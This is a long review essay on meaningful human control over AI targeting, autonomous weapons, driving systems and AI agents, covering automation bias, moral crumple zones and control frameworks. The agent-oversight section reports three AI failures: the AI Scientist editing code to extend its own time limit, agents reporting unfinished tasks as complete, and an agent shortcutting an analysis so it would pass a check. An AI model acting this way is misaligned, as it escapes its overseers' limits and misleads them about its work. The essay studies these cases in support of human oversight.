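Hegseth's statement may well be true, but it is about who approved the strikes, and the critics are asking whether those people could check what they were approving. At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting might move faster than people can verify (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what its designers intended, but that its users might be unable to keep up. To settle the dispute, investigators would need to know how long officers spent on each target, what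 they checked, and how often they rejected one.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person closest to it is often the easiest to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

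One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot stopped working and the pilots had to take over. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift). The plane then tilted so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to make things worse. Neither of the two pilots at the controls could feel what the other was doing with his stick.

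The pilots could steer the plane but didn't understand what it was doing, so they met the causal condition for control but not the epistemic one. French investigators listed several causes, including training and the plane's feedback to the pilots, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had started replacing them on other aircraft. For decades, American aviation rules have made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating an aircraft, even as computers have taken over much of the flying.

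Elish allows that operators in a moral crumple zone may be partly at fault. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and she accepts that this made the accident worse. But they believed there was too much water in the system, and the control room had no direct indicator that could have shown them they were wrong. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging. She objects that public accounts blamed the operators and paid too little attention to the designers, managers and regulators.

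The same is true of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Video showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the crash, and the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's original automatic braking would probably have prevented the collision, but it did not work while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver may deserve some blame for not watching the road, but giving her all of it would be unfair.

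A moral crumple zone is in one way the reverse of a responsibility gap, because someone is held responsible for more than her share. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day could become one, since she would formally meet the requirement that someone be responsible but have little chance of catching a mistake.

Operators do not always take the blame when an automated system fails. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public, and that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction. She also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall, so the remedy is to distribute blame more accurately, not necessarily to automate less.

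### Do these systems wear away moral judgement?

The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, thinks the damage goes deeper than occasional mistakes and misplaced blame. She is concerned with weapons that use AI to find and propose targets while a person still approves the attack. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

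1. To make a moral decision, a person needs to understand what she is deciding, have time to think about it, and treat the decision as her own.
2. AI targeting systems make all three difficult.
3. A person who approves their recommendations is therefore seldom making a moral decision in the full sense.
4. People who seldom make moral decisions become worse at making them.
5. Therefore, these systems wear away the capacity for moral judgement that human control depends on.

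She supports the second step with three kinds of limit. The first is cognitive. People working with computers tend to reason quickly and automatically, ignoring doubt and missing evidence, and they treat the machine as an expert. The second is epistemic. If a commander orders an attack that seems to rest on racial prejudice, an operator who knows him may be able to recognise the prejudice and challenge the order. The operator cannot judge software this way without knowing what data it learned from. The third limit is time, since armies want AI largely because it is fast. Predictions about the enemy's next move also create a sense of urgency, which encourages people to act instead of deliberating.

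The experiments support part of this. Skitka's students often followed the aid even when the correct reading was in front of them, and those who made the most errors tended to feel that responsibility had passed to the machine. But the students as a group rejected about a third of the aid's wrong instructions, and the cadets did better than the civilians. The third step is therefore too strong as a claim about everyone who works with such systems.

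The fourth step has the least evidence. Elish cites research showing that people's skills decline when automation takes over a task, and the two junior pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours monitoring an automated aircraft. Moral judgement may decline in the same way, though this is less clear because people also practise it at home and among friends. The experiments on automation bias each test people over a short period, so they can show that people failed to use their judgement but not that it is declining. A better test would give difficult cases, without any software, to officers who had worked with targeting software for years and to similar officers who had not, and compare their judgements.

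### Training, time and better interfaces

One reply to Schwarz is that armies can train people to resist automation bias. She concedes that training and long experience might overcome the cognitive limits, but argues that engineers update AI systems so often that operators may never form an accurate idea of how the current version behaves.

The West Point experiment suggests that some useful habits do not depend on knowing a particular version of the software. The cadets had never used the imaginary algorithm, yet they relied on it less when they read that it was still in testing. However, Kahn and colleagues chose at random whether each recommendation was correct, so the algorithm described as well tested was no more accurate than the one described as still in testing. The cadets responded sensibly to the label, but such caution is useful only if the label is true. An army that wanted to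 rely on this habit would have to retest its software after each important update and tell operators the results.

More time would help, though perhaps less than one might expect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned correct judgements about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their mistakes were larger under time pressure. Time is more clearly necessary for deciding whether an attack's military advantage justifies the loss of life, because nobody can weigh the two in a few seconds.

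Armies can often create this time by employing more people. Spending 15 minutes on each of 400 targets a day would take 100 hours, or about 13 officers working eight-hour shifts. AI can save far more staff than that. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The lack of time that worries Schwarz is therefore partly a choice about how to use the people the software frees.

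Adding staff would not help when the target may disappear within minutes or a rocket is already in the air. Commanders may also resist any delay, because the side that decides faster has an advantage. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. If he is right, slowing down would often harm an army less than its commanders fear.

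Better interfaces could make checking easier. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people are less likely to follow a machine's mistakes if they must make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. Explanations can make people rely on the machine too much, but they reduce this overreliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. Deciding first does not fully solve the problem, because the civilians, cadets and pathologists all did so and some of them still replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

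According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether she can intervene successfully. Training, time and interfaces can improve all three when there is a fact to check. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. An analyst who doubts that a building is a barracks, for example, can ask for a recent photograph. But none of these experiments measured how well people given a machine's recommendation judge whether destroying the barracks is worth the risk to a school next door.

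## Can control be exercised before the system acts?

An officer with a few seconds to check a machine's recommendation has little chance to control what happens next. Some writers therefore look for control in earlier decisions, such as what a system is for, where it may operate, and whether to use it at all. People usually have more time and more colleagues to consult when they make these decisions, and they can make them even for a system that nobody will be able to reach once it is running. But they have to judge situations that haven't happened yet.

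### The pilot who never sees the target

Ordinary bombing already depends heavily on decisions made beforehand. In *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof describes a planned night attack on a military compound. Her research on targeting included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

Before take-off, the pilot of an F-16 receives a description of the target compound, its coordinates, the recommended bombs, the point they should hit, an estimate of harm to civilians, and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. Cloud and heavy rain are forecast, so the pilot will probably see neither the compound nor its surroundings. He flies within range of the compound, and the computer suggests when to release the bombs. He presses a switch, and they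 steer themselves to the coordinates by satellite. If the risk to civilians is low, he may not have to ask for permission. He never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses whether the attack is lawful.

Roff and Moyes would doubt that this pilot exercises control, because they don't count merely pressing a button in response to a computer prompt as control. One could answer that, if his briefing was good, he knows what the target is and what effect to expect. Ekelhof thinks it is a mistake to focus on the pilot, because control is distributed among the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate harm and choose weapons. She would rather ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions.

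She is right that a test of the pilot's control alone would miss most of the human judgement behind the attack. But distributed control can be inadequate, because each person in the chain may assume that someone else has checked the important facts. Her planners also approved one compound, which could not move. A planner who sends an autonomous weapon to look for tanks in a valley approves a type of target, without knowing which tanks it will find or who will be near them. Her example is therefore better support for advance control over an attack on a known building than over a search for unknown vehicles.

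Trabucco's article for the Modern War Institute extends the chain back to the people who build the weapon. So many people contribute to an autonomous weapon that it can be hard to know whom to blame, a difficulty that writers on responsibility call the problem of many hands. Trabucco treats each person's contribution as an opportunity for control. Developers set the boundaries of a weapon's behaviour, and planners decide whether to use it in a particular environment. Even the design of a screen can affect an attack, since an operator may react differently to "95% likely to be hostile" than to "a one-in-twenty chance of not being hostile".

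Trabucco does not claim that these contributions always amount to meaningful control. Her drone strike example shows why they might not. The developers, the planner and the operator all influenced what happened, but none of them decided that the drone should fire at that vehicle.

### Limits that last after launch

Wood (2026) goes further, arguing that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can guide it or call it back after launch. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people define a weapon's rules, and the firing loop, in which the weapon follows them, and argues that human control depends on the policy loop.

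One of his examples is a weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large tractor. Before launching it, its commander can limit what it might do. She can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks are still deployed. She can require all its sensors to agree before it attacks, and switch off the vibration sensor where soft ground would make it useless. She can also give it a list of markings it must not attack and set it to deactivate after an hour. Its equipment also limits what it can do, since a weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away.

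Wood thinks that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask too much when they require a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. They concluded that autonomous weapons would probably fail this condition. He replies that a thermostat fails it too, although we control thermostats. Suppose he sets his office to 72°F, forgetting that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and may become ill if the room is too cold. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, but he still controls it, even though he has failed in his duty to his colleague.

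The example is convincing partly because most people can get up and change a thermostat. Wood anticipates this and supposes that he can change the setting only early in the morning. But then it seems more natural to say that he controlled the setting and later had no control over the temperature. The same is true of a commander who cannot recall a weapon after launching it.

He argues more broadly that people control their actions but never fully control the outcomes. A man who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, but uses it with criminal negligence. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from knows that civilians might be inside. If they are, he has been unlucky, but he has not lost control of the grenade. Similarly, if the anti-tank weapon hits a bulldozer despite the commander's precautions, she was still in control, because she knew this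 could happen and launched the weapon anyway.

This resembles Himmelreich's view that a commander controls the risk she creates, and it is a good reason to hold her accountable for the launch. It is a weak standard of safety, since the man firing into the air meets it. Wood adds requirements that the man does not fully meet. Users must know a system well enough to reasonably foresee its effects and to limit them, armies must act in good faith, and weapons must not keep learning during a mission. Wood also accepts that an attack can be under control and still be unlawful. In his account, then, the careful choice of limits protects civilians, and the idea of control mainly serves to identify who must choose them.

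Wood calls the demand for control over individual attacks a ban in disguise, because it would rule out missile defences that armies have used for decades. The charge is partly unfair to Article 36, whose memorandum on sensor-fused weapons had already described control through choices made before launch. The two sides mainly disagree about how much one decision can cover. Article 36 wanted a new human judgement for each attack, whereas Wood recommends narrow limits on place and time but gives no general rule for how narrow they must be.

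### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood calls a system "will-extending" if it lets people carry out their own intentions more fully. If a commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map, and launches a weapon that she knows can do this, each vehicle it attacks is one she wanted to destroy. A "will-offloading" system leads people to defer to the machine instead of using their own judgement. His main example is decision-support software, which sifts intelligence and recommends targets. An officer who routinely accepts its recommendations still orders each strike, but Wood thinks she has stopped acting as a moral agent. A weapon that nobody can recall may therefore leave people with more control than software that only recommends targets.

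One could object that officers also set the parameters of decision-support software. Wood replies that the order of events is different. Anyone who launches a weapon that cannot be recalled has to think about targets, bystanders and limits first, while the user of a recommendation often starts from the machine's answer, which then shapes her thinking. This is plausible, but it depends on how people behave. A hurried commander might copy her limits from a template, and a careful analyst might reach her own view before looking at the software's. Wood accepts that, with good design and training, decision-support software can improve people's judgement. His terms are therefore better suited to describing how people use a system than what kind of machine it is.

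The distinction between extending and offloading one's will partly matches the one between evaluative and operative agency. When a system extends someone's will, she can evaluate while the machine acts. When she offloads her will, the software produces something that looks like an evaluation and she acts on it. But a system can also extend a will that involves no evaluation. A commander might want to destroy every tank because she is angry, or because a rival destroyed more last week. If she knows her weapon well, it will extend her will perfectly, even though she never asked whether the attack was worthwhile.

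Sometimes nobody makes a necessary evaluation, even though nobody has delegated it to a machine. Suppose one of the tanks has stopped beside a farmhouse that isn't on the map. Somebody ought to consider whether destroying this tank justifies the danger to the family inside, but the weapon cannot, and the commander does not know about the house. She has not deferred to the weapon's judgement, because no judgement about the family has been made.

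### Command, and the power to stop

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want armies to aim for command instead of control. They base the idea on mission command, which goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. A leader explains a mission's purpose, the result she wants and how much risk is acceptable, then lets her subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Under meaningful human command, a machine would likewise act on its own within the commander's intent. Devitt had introduced the term in 2023 for a somewhat different idea, inspired by advance care directives in medicine. In that version, people specify beforehand what a system may do in a range of scenarios.

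Hepworth and colleagues give two military reasons for the change. An enemy can disrupt the communication link that direct control requires, and waiting for a human removes the advantage of a fast machine. Their disagreement with defenders of meaningful human control is partly about what the term means, because Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. The designer of the hospital shuttle had meaningful human control by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's definition, but would not have it by this one.

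There is also a substantive disagreement about what the machine must be able to do. Mission command relies on subordinates who notice when the original plan no longer serves its purpose. A lieutenant ordered to take a bridge so that supplies can cross will not blow it up to get rid of its defenders, but a machine might, unless someone had told it to keep the bridge intact. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce an assessment of which principles of mission command could apply to machines. Competence and the acceptance of risk could apply, mutual trust could not, and shared understanding, commander's intent and initiative could apply only in some respects. So a commander must either spell out the limits herself, as Wood recommends, or rely on a machine to make some of the evaluations a good lieutenant makes.

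Miller (2025) would prohibit weapons that people cannot override after launch. He argues that moral concepts such as innocence do not reduce to physical features that a sensor can detect, so programmers have to use substitutes, such as an instruction to shoot only at two-legged figures who carry weapons, wear a certain colour and are not close to anyone else. He also finds it very hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override when they could include one.

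Miller prefers weapons that need a human decision for each attack, wherever these can do the job. In some kinds of combat they cannot, and there he thinks that on-the-loop weapons may be acceptable. The operator must be able to shut the weapon down, and doing so must leave his own side no worse off than if he had never switched it on. He distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | What people can do with the override | Is the weapon acceptable? |
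|---|---|---|
| There is enough time and information to consider each target. | Make an informed judgement about each attack. | Yes, in principle. |
| A very large number of attackers arrive, such as enemy fighter aircraft, with no civilians in the area. | Decide whether the response should start, and stop it at any time, but not judge each target. | Possibly, though the weapon might mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's. |
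| A single attacker approaches too fast for human judgement, with civilians close by. | Press the button, but without time to judge whether they should. | Possibly, if failing to stop the attacker would cause massive civilian harm. |

The override adds little in the last situation. If nobody has time to judge whether to use it, people have to exercise their control when they decide to deploy the weapon, as they do with Wood's. Miller says the commanders who make this decision together are jointly responsible for the result, and that planning such deployments in advance could become one of their official duties. The weapons he would allow are therefore closer to some of those he would prohibit than his ban suggests.

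An override is still useful if a weapon malfunctions slowly enough for people to notice, or if a ceasefire begins. Miller asks why anyone would leave it out, and one answer, from the military argument for command, is that an enemy may be able to jam the link. Engineers could make the weapon shut down whenever it loses contact. That would be worth the occasional lost opportunity for a weapon that hunts tanks near villages, but it would give attackers an easy way to switch off a weapon that defends a town against missiles.

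### Agents that act in many small steps

AI agents seldom take actions as drastic as firing a missile, but they can take too many for anyone to approve each one. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that manages email for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies and arranges or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If it handled forty items in an hour and she spent a minute checking each, she would have only twenty minutes left for other work.

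Checking a few items would not be enough either, because the harm may come from the pattern of decisions. Suppose the agent declines twelve meetings in a week, nine of them with students. Each refusal is reasonable, because students tend to ask at short notice, when her diary is already full. But together they mean she is neglecting her students, which she would never have agreed to.

Baum and colleagues propose that she set out a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It would contain:

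- the purposes the agent should pursue, and their priority;
- the limits of its authority;
- the considerations it should weigh when its instructions do not settle a case;
- the conditions under which it must stop and ask a person.

She might write that supervising students takes priority over giving interviews, that unpublished manuscripts must stay within the group, and that the agent must ask her before refusing the same student a second time. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. She can still intervene during the work, but mostly at points she has chosen in advance.

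The agenda consists mainly of reasons at the distal end of the proximal-distal scale. Baum and colleagues think it also answers Veluwenkamp's worry about reasons that belong to nobody in particular, because the head of the group has a special reason to make time for these students as their supervisor. This answer works when the person in charge has a role that gives her such reasons, and Baum and colleagues accept that their account is limited to those cases.

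An agenda is more flexible than the limits on Wood's weapon. The agent may normally decline requests from journalists, for example, but not if the journalist is an old collaborator of its user. The agent must therefore recognise which facts matter. Baum and colleagues cite a test of working agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete. They say people should postpone using current systems for high-risk work if those systems cannot follow an agenda in a form that people can inspect and revise. They also admit that agendas and inspection records could create an appearance of control that nobody exercises. Their framework can help people recognise this but does not prevent it.

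In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research organisation Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that the user of an agent delegates discretion as well as action, because the agent also decides how to pursue the goal. They call the work of preparing the agent "steering". A user can restrict which files the agent may open, give it a budget, or require it to ask before important actions. She can also guide it by revising its plan or doing part of the task herself. All of this requires her to anticipate what might go wrong.

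Limits are also useless if the agent can change them. In 2024 Sakana AI tested a system called the AI Scientist, which ran experiments under a time limit. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Designers should therefore put limits where the agent cannot change them. For example, a weapon's fuel supply limits its range regardless of its software.

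Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly's data to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the results were within the permitted margin and would have passed a check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. The method would have failed with a less typical fly, which is the same kind of fault as recognising huskies by the absence of snow.

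Such audits take a lot of time. In an example that Passi and Singh take from another study, five cooperating agents had to find which two cities where American presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read, to answer a question that called for two words. Baum and colleagues leave systems of several interacting agents, like this one, for later work.

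Monitoring an agent while it works is harder still, but a well-chosen signal can help. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so lines plotting their positions should move in opposite directions. A scientist in the laboratory could glance at this plot and see whether an analysis had gone badly wrong. The plot would not reveal every mistake. If the agent confused two ways of numbering video frames, every label would be off by one frame and the lines would still look normal. Passi and Singh conclude that users cannot supervise agents on their own. The companies that build agents have to make their work easier to inspect, and the organisations that use them have to give people the time, training and authority to act on what they find.

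### Situations nobody foresaw

The main objection to advance control is that people cannot judge a situation they have never thought of. Miller's comparison of war with chess supports this objection. A chess player knows the board, the pieces and every rule before the game begins, but in war, whether harm to civilians is excessive depends partly on what is at stake in the battle, which may change while a weapon is in the air.

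Suppose a commander sends the anti-tank weapon into an empty valley for an hour at night. After twenty minutes, the crew of one tank surrenders, and nearby villagers gather around it while its engine is still running. The radar, sound and vibrations all match a tank, so the weapon attacks. The commander had thought carefully about tractors and bulldozers, but not about a crew surrendering or villagers gathering around a tank.

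One reply is that some limits work even if nobody knows what they will prevent. If she had set the weapon to deactivate after ten minutes, the villagers would have been safe, although she had no idea that they would be there. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each minute that something happens that would make her want to cancel the attack. The chance that it happens at least once in t minutes is:

1 − 0.99ᵗ

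This comes to about 10% for ten minutes, 45% for an hour, and more than 99% for the nine hours that a newer Harpy can spend searching. The real chance will vary with the place and the battle, but the calculation shows why search time matters so much. Search time also limits Wood's comparison with ordinary weapons, because a bullet or a grenade can also kill someone its user did not expect, but usually does so within seconds of her decision.

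Another reply, based on Baum and colleagues' conditions for asking a person, is that a system could stop whenever it meets something unfamiliar. This helps only if the system can detect that something is unfamiliar. Nothing would prompt the anti-tank weapon to stop, because the surrendering crew's tank gives exactly the signals the weapon is designed to detect. A weapon that nobody can reach also cannot ask for help, so at best it can hold fire.

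People can also learn from situations they failed to foresee and revise their instructions. This may be enough for the research group, because the supervisor can apologise to her students and see them next week. Armies can also learn from their mistakes, but that will not help the villagers. Revision is therefore a good substitute for foresight only where mistakes are small, frequent and reversible.

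Baum and colleagues also argue that someone is answerable for harm that nobody could foresee. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's colleagues, replies that taking precautions against a type of harm is already a way of responding to those reasons. The commander could not have known about these villagers, but she knew that civilians might appear and could take precautions. She therefore owes the villagers' families an explanation, even if she did everything anyone could reasonably expect and deserves no blame. This argument is persuasive about her duty to explain the launch, but it does not mean that she judged the deaths acceptable, because she never had the chance to consider them.

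A commander judges a policy in advance, such as attacking anything in this valley that matches a tank for the next ten minutes. Her judgement also covers each attack as long as the attacks do not differ in ways that would have changed her mind. Such differences are probably absent when missiles approach a warship on an empty sea, but they may well arise with tanks near a village, and they become more likely the longer the weapon searches. She can narrow the policy or keep someone able to reconsider an attack before it happens. Only the second option allows for the mercy that Leveringhaus valued.

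## How has the idea been turned into rules for design and use?

The principle that a system must respond to human reasons doesn't much help a commander planning a launch decide whether ten minutes is short enough, or an engineer designing a car decide what it should do when its driver looks away. Researchers have therefore tried to turn meaningful human control into requirements that designers can build into a system and other people can check. The European Union has written similar requirements into law under the name of human oversight.

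### Four properties, applied to hiring

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) translate the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties. They use "system" to mean the people involved as well as the software.

- Moral boundaries: people have stated explicitly in which conditions the system may morally operate, and the software stays within them.
- Compatible representations: the people and the software represent the task, the situation and each other's abilities in ways that fit together.
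- Matched responsibility: people have the ability and authority to control whatever they are responsible for.
- Explicit links: investigators can connect the system's actions to decisions by people who were aware of their moral responsibility.

One of their cases is software that screens job applicants, who record video answers to set questions. The software scores facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice as signs of traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. It was trained on interviews with current employees and on their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a passing score, and the software lists the applicants who reach it. Nobody receives an explanation of the scores, and applicants never see theirs. The employer hopes to save money and hire a more diverse staff.

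These moral boundaries are the "moral operational design domain" that Kozlovski discusses. Carmakers define only the conditions in which a car can drive itself, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which a system ought to operate. A person can injure someone with a hammer, for example, but ought to use it only on nails. The hiring software can score anyone who has a camera, but applicants may object to losing control over how they present themselves. After consulting them, the employer might forbid scoring facial expressions because it disadvantages people with facial paralysis. Engineers could enforce that boundary by removing the input. "Do not discriminate" would be harder to program because people disagree about what it requires. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect such boundaries to remain blurred, and they want people to decide when a system should depart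 from them and whether to use it at all.

Incompatible representations are most obviously dangerous in a car, where the driver and the software may each treat the other as in control. In hiring, the people and the software need compatible representations of competence. A manager may think of a creative employee as someone who solves unusual problems, while the software represents creativity as a pattern of expressions, words and tones found among existing staff. If most of the staff with good reviews are men in their thirties, the pattern may include their mannerisms, which would work against the employer's wish for diversity.

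For matched responsibility, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier research on people who share control with machines:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should be responsible only for what she has the authority to control, and have authority only over what she is able to control. The hiring manager has the authority to choose whom to hire, but if she simply signs off its recommendations, she has little ability to correct the software's mistakes. She sees only the applicants who passed, so she can't notice a good one whom the software rejected. The employer could give her time to watch a sample of the rejected applicants' interviews. It could also satisfy this rule without giving her more control, by declaring her responsible for nothing.

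The requirement of explicit links rules out this evasion, because somebody must be responsible for what the system does. Suppose the head of personnel sets the passing score at 70 out of 100. She should realise that she is rejecting people by doing so and may have to answer for it. If an applicant later complains, investigators should be able to find her decision, along with the decisions of those who chose the training interviews. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want organisations to record all relevant decisions about design, use and policy. They acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. Such a record would be good evidence of who decided but weaker evidence of what that person understood, because she might tick a box to confirm that she had considered the moral implications without giving them any more thought.

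The hiring system does badly on all four properties. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a system completely lacking any one of them is not under meaningful human control, and that even a system with all four may not be fully under control. They do not specify how much of each property is enough, because they think this depends on the setting. The properties could therefore help an employer find weaknesses in the software, but an inspector would need other criteria as well to decide whether it passes.

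### Five levels of control over weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, do set thresholds, though only for weapons. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from the most human control to the least:

| Level | What the program does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack |
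| L2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack |
| L3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack |
| L4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises and can abort the attack |
| L5 | Selects and attacks targets | Sets the mission's goals beforehand and has no further part |

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require L1 or L2 for every weapon by default, but states could agree on exceptions in the form of "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of control these facts require.

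One of their exceptions concerns targets that people have identified in advance. Suppose planners decide to destroy an ammunition depot with a missile that can recognise it. The rule would work like this:

- What: the depot is a military objective that planners have already chosen and located, so the required level can drop to L3.
- Where: the surroundings may have changed since then, so an operator must confirm that the attack would still be lawful. She would refuse if refugees had moved into the depot.
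- How: the missile flies straight to the depot and does not search, learn or coordinate with other missiles, so nothing about the way it works calls for a higher level.

The missile may therefore pick out the depot by itself, but it needs the operator's approval to attack. A drone that could circle for hours would behave less predictably, which would favour returning to L1 or L2. The default would apply if the army instead wanted to destroy lorries leaving the depot, because nobody has chosen those lorries in advance. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow L3 for such a search in a desert or on the high seas if no civilians were present, but someone would still have to check whether the people under attack were surrendering or wounded.

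Amoroso and Tamburrini accept L4 only for defensive systems, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. They reject L5 unless the limits on time and place are so tight that a human is really making the targeting decisions. For example, a person might fire several missiles at a particular line of tanks and leave the missiles to divide the tanks among themselves. They count this as L1, because the person chose all the tanks.

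The British Brimstone missile is a harder case because it can search a "kill box" that an operator has marked on a map and attack what it finds there. Wood might accept this if the box were small enough, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make it an exception, because the missile chooses the target. They point out that an early version, which worked only this way, was incompatible with British rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a human select the target. This is good evidence that the early version was unsuitable for that war, but it does not show that nobody could control the missile over an empty sea.

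Such rules can also conflict. A missile shield that learned from experience would qualify for L4 because of its mission, but its learning would count in favour of L1 or L2. Nobody could choose among incoming rockets in a few seconds, so L1 and L2 would defeat the shield's purpose. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that defences against very sudden attacks may need special rules. Designers might, for instance, use colours on the operator's screen to show how closely an incoming object resembles known projectiles.

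A more serious difficulty is that the levels describe a person's role, not how well she can perform it. An officer who picks ten names a minute from a list of suggested targets is at L2, so her control counts as higher than that of someone at L4 who watches a missile shield when no attack is under way. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add requirements for training and design. Operators must learn about automation bias, and the weapon must present its information and its reasons for proposing an attack in a form they can understand. When Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote, the reasons for the output of most deep neural networks, the kind of program behind much of modern AI, could not be presented this way. They concluded that weapons that failed this requirement were incompatible with meaningful human control. Much of the protection in their scheme comes from the added requirements, since L2 alone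 would permit the hurried approvals that worry Schwarz.

### Scoring who controls a car

Engineers have tried to measure how well people meet such requirements in cars. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, bring together several years of research at Delft University of Technology. It includes a scoring method for the tracing condition called the evaluation cascade. Assessors score each person involved with the car from 0 to 5 on four aspects of control. For each aspect they take the highest score that anyone receives, but the result can't be higher than the result for the aspect before it:

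result = the lower of (the previous result, the highest score on this aspect)

The researchers applied the method to a car that either a driver or its software can drive:

| Aspect | Result out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Operational control over the car | 5 |
| Involvement of a human | 4 |
| A person's ability to understand and use the system | 2 |
| A person's understanding of their own moral responsibility | 2 |

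The last result is also the final score, so the car received 2 out of 5. Something was clearly steering it, and people were involved, but nobody scored more than 2 for understanding it. The formula therefore limited the result for moral responsibility to 2, even if the driver understood her responsibility perfectly. The scores are subjective judgements about one type of car, so the exact number means little. They are more useful for locating the weakness, which here is people's understanding of the car, so a better steering wheel would not improve the final score.

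The method can also hide a serious gap, because it takes the highest score for each aspect separately. In the earlier case of the drone that fails in snow, the engineers might score 5 for understanding and 1 for responsibility, while the commander scores 1 for understanding and 5 for responsibility. If the first two aspects also score 5, the drone receives 5 out of 5, yet the tracing condition fails because no single person meets both requirements. Assessors could avoid this by taking each person's lower score on these two aspects and then using the highest of those, which would give the drone a 1.

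It may be hard to raise the car's score by training drivers. In a discussion with the Delft researchers, 11 Dutch driving examiners said that nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure that drivers understood the assistance systems in their cars. They also opposed making the monitoring of an automated system a driver's main task or adding it to driving lessons. They thought such monitoring would take extensive training and personal qualities that not everyone has. This was a small group, but its view fits the evidence that people are poor at watching machines that rarely fail. If the examiners are right, manufacturers should design cars that need less monitoring.

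### Updates and backups

Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) extends this work to autonomous systems in general. The framework places a machine and its user at the centre, and a remote supervisor may stand at the edge of this pair. Further out are designers, trainers and the surroundings, and furthest away are regulators and society. Anyone applying the framework has to identify who can influence the system at each distance and check whether they have the knowledge and ability to do so.

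Calvert pays particular attention to how control changes after a system enters service, and distinguishes two kinds of updating. In distal updating, people further from the machine deliberately change it or retrain its user. After a crash, for example, public pressure might lead a regulator to demand new software from the manufacturer. In proximal updating, the user or the machine learns from experience, as when a driver discovers that her car brakes late on wet roads.

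Experience can also reduce control. A driver may learn from many uneventful trips that she doesn't need to watch the road, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention drivers who speed when their car helps them steer. Learning by machines also has both benefits and risks. Calvert expects it to improve a system's performance, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini treat it as a reason for closer human control, and Wood would not allow a weapon to learn during a mission. Calvert still wants people to keep evaluating systems in use, which would be most valuable after a machine or its user has learned something new.

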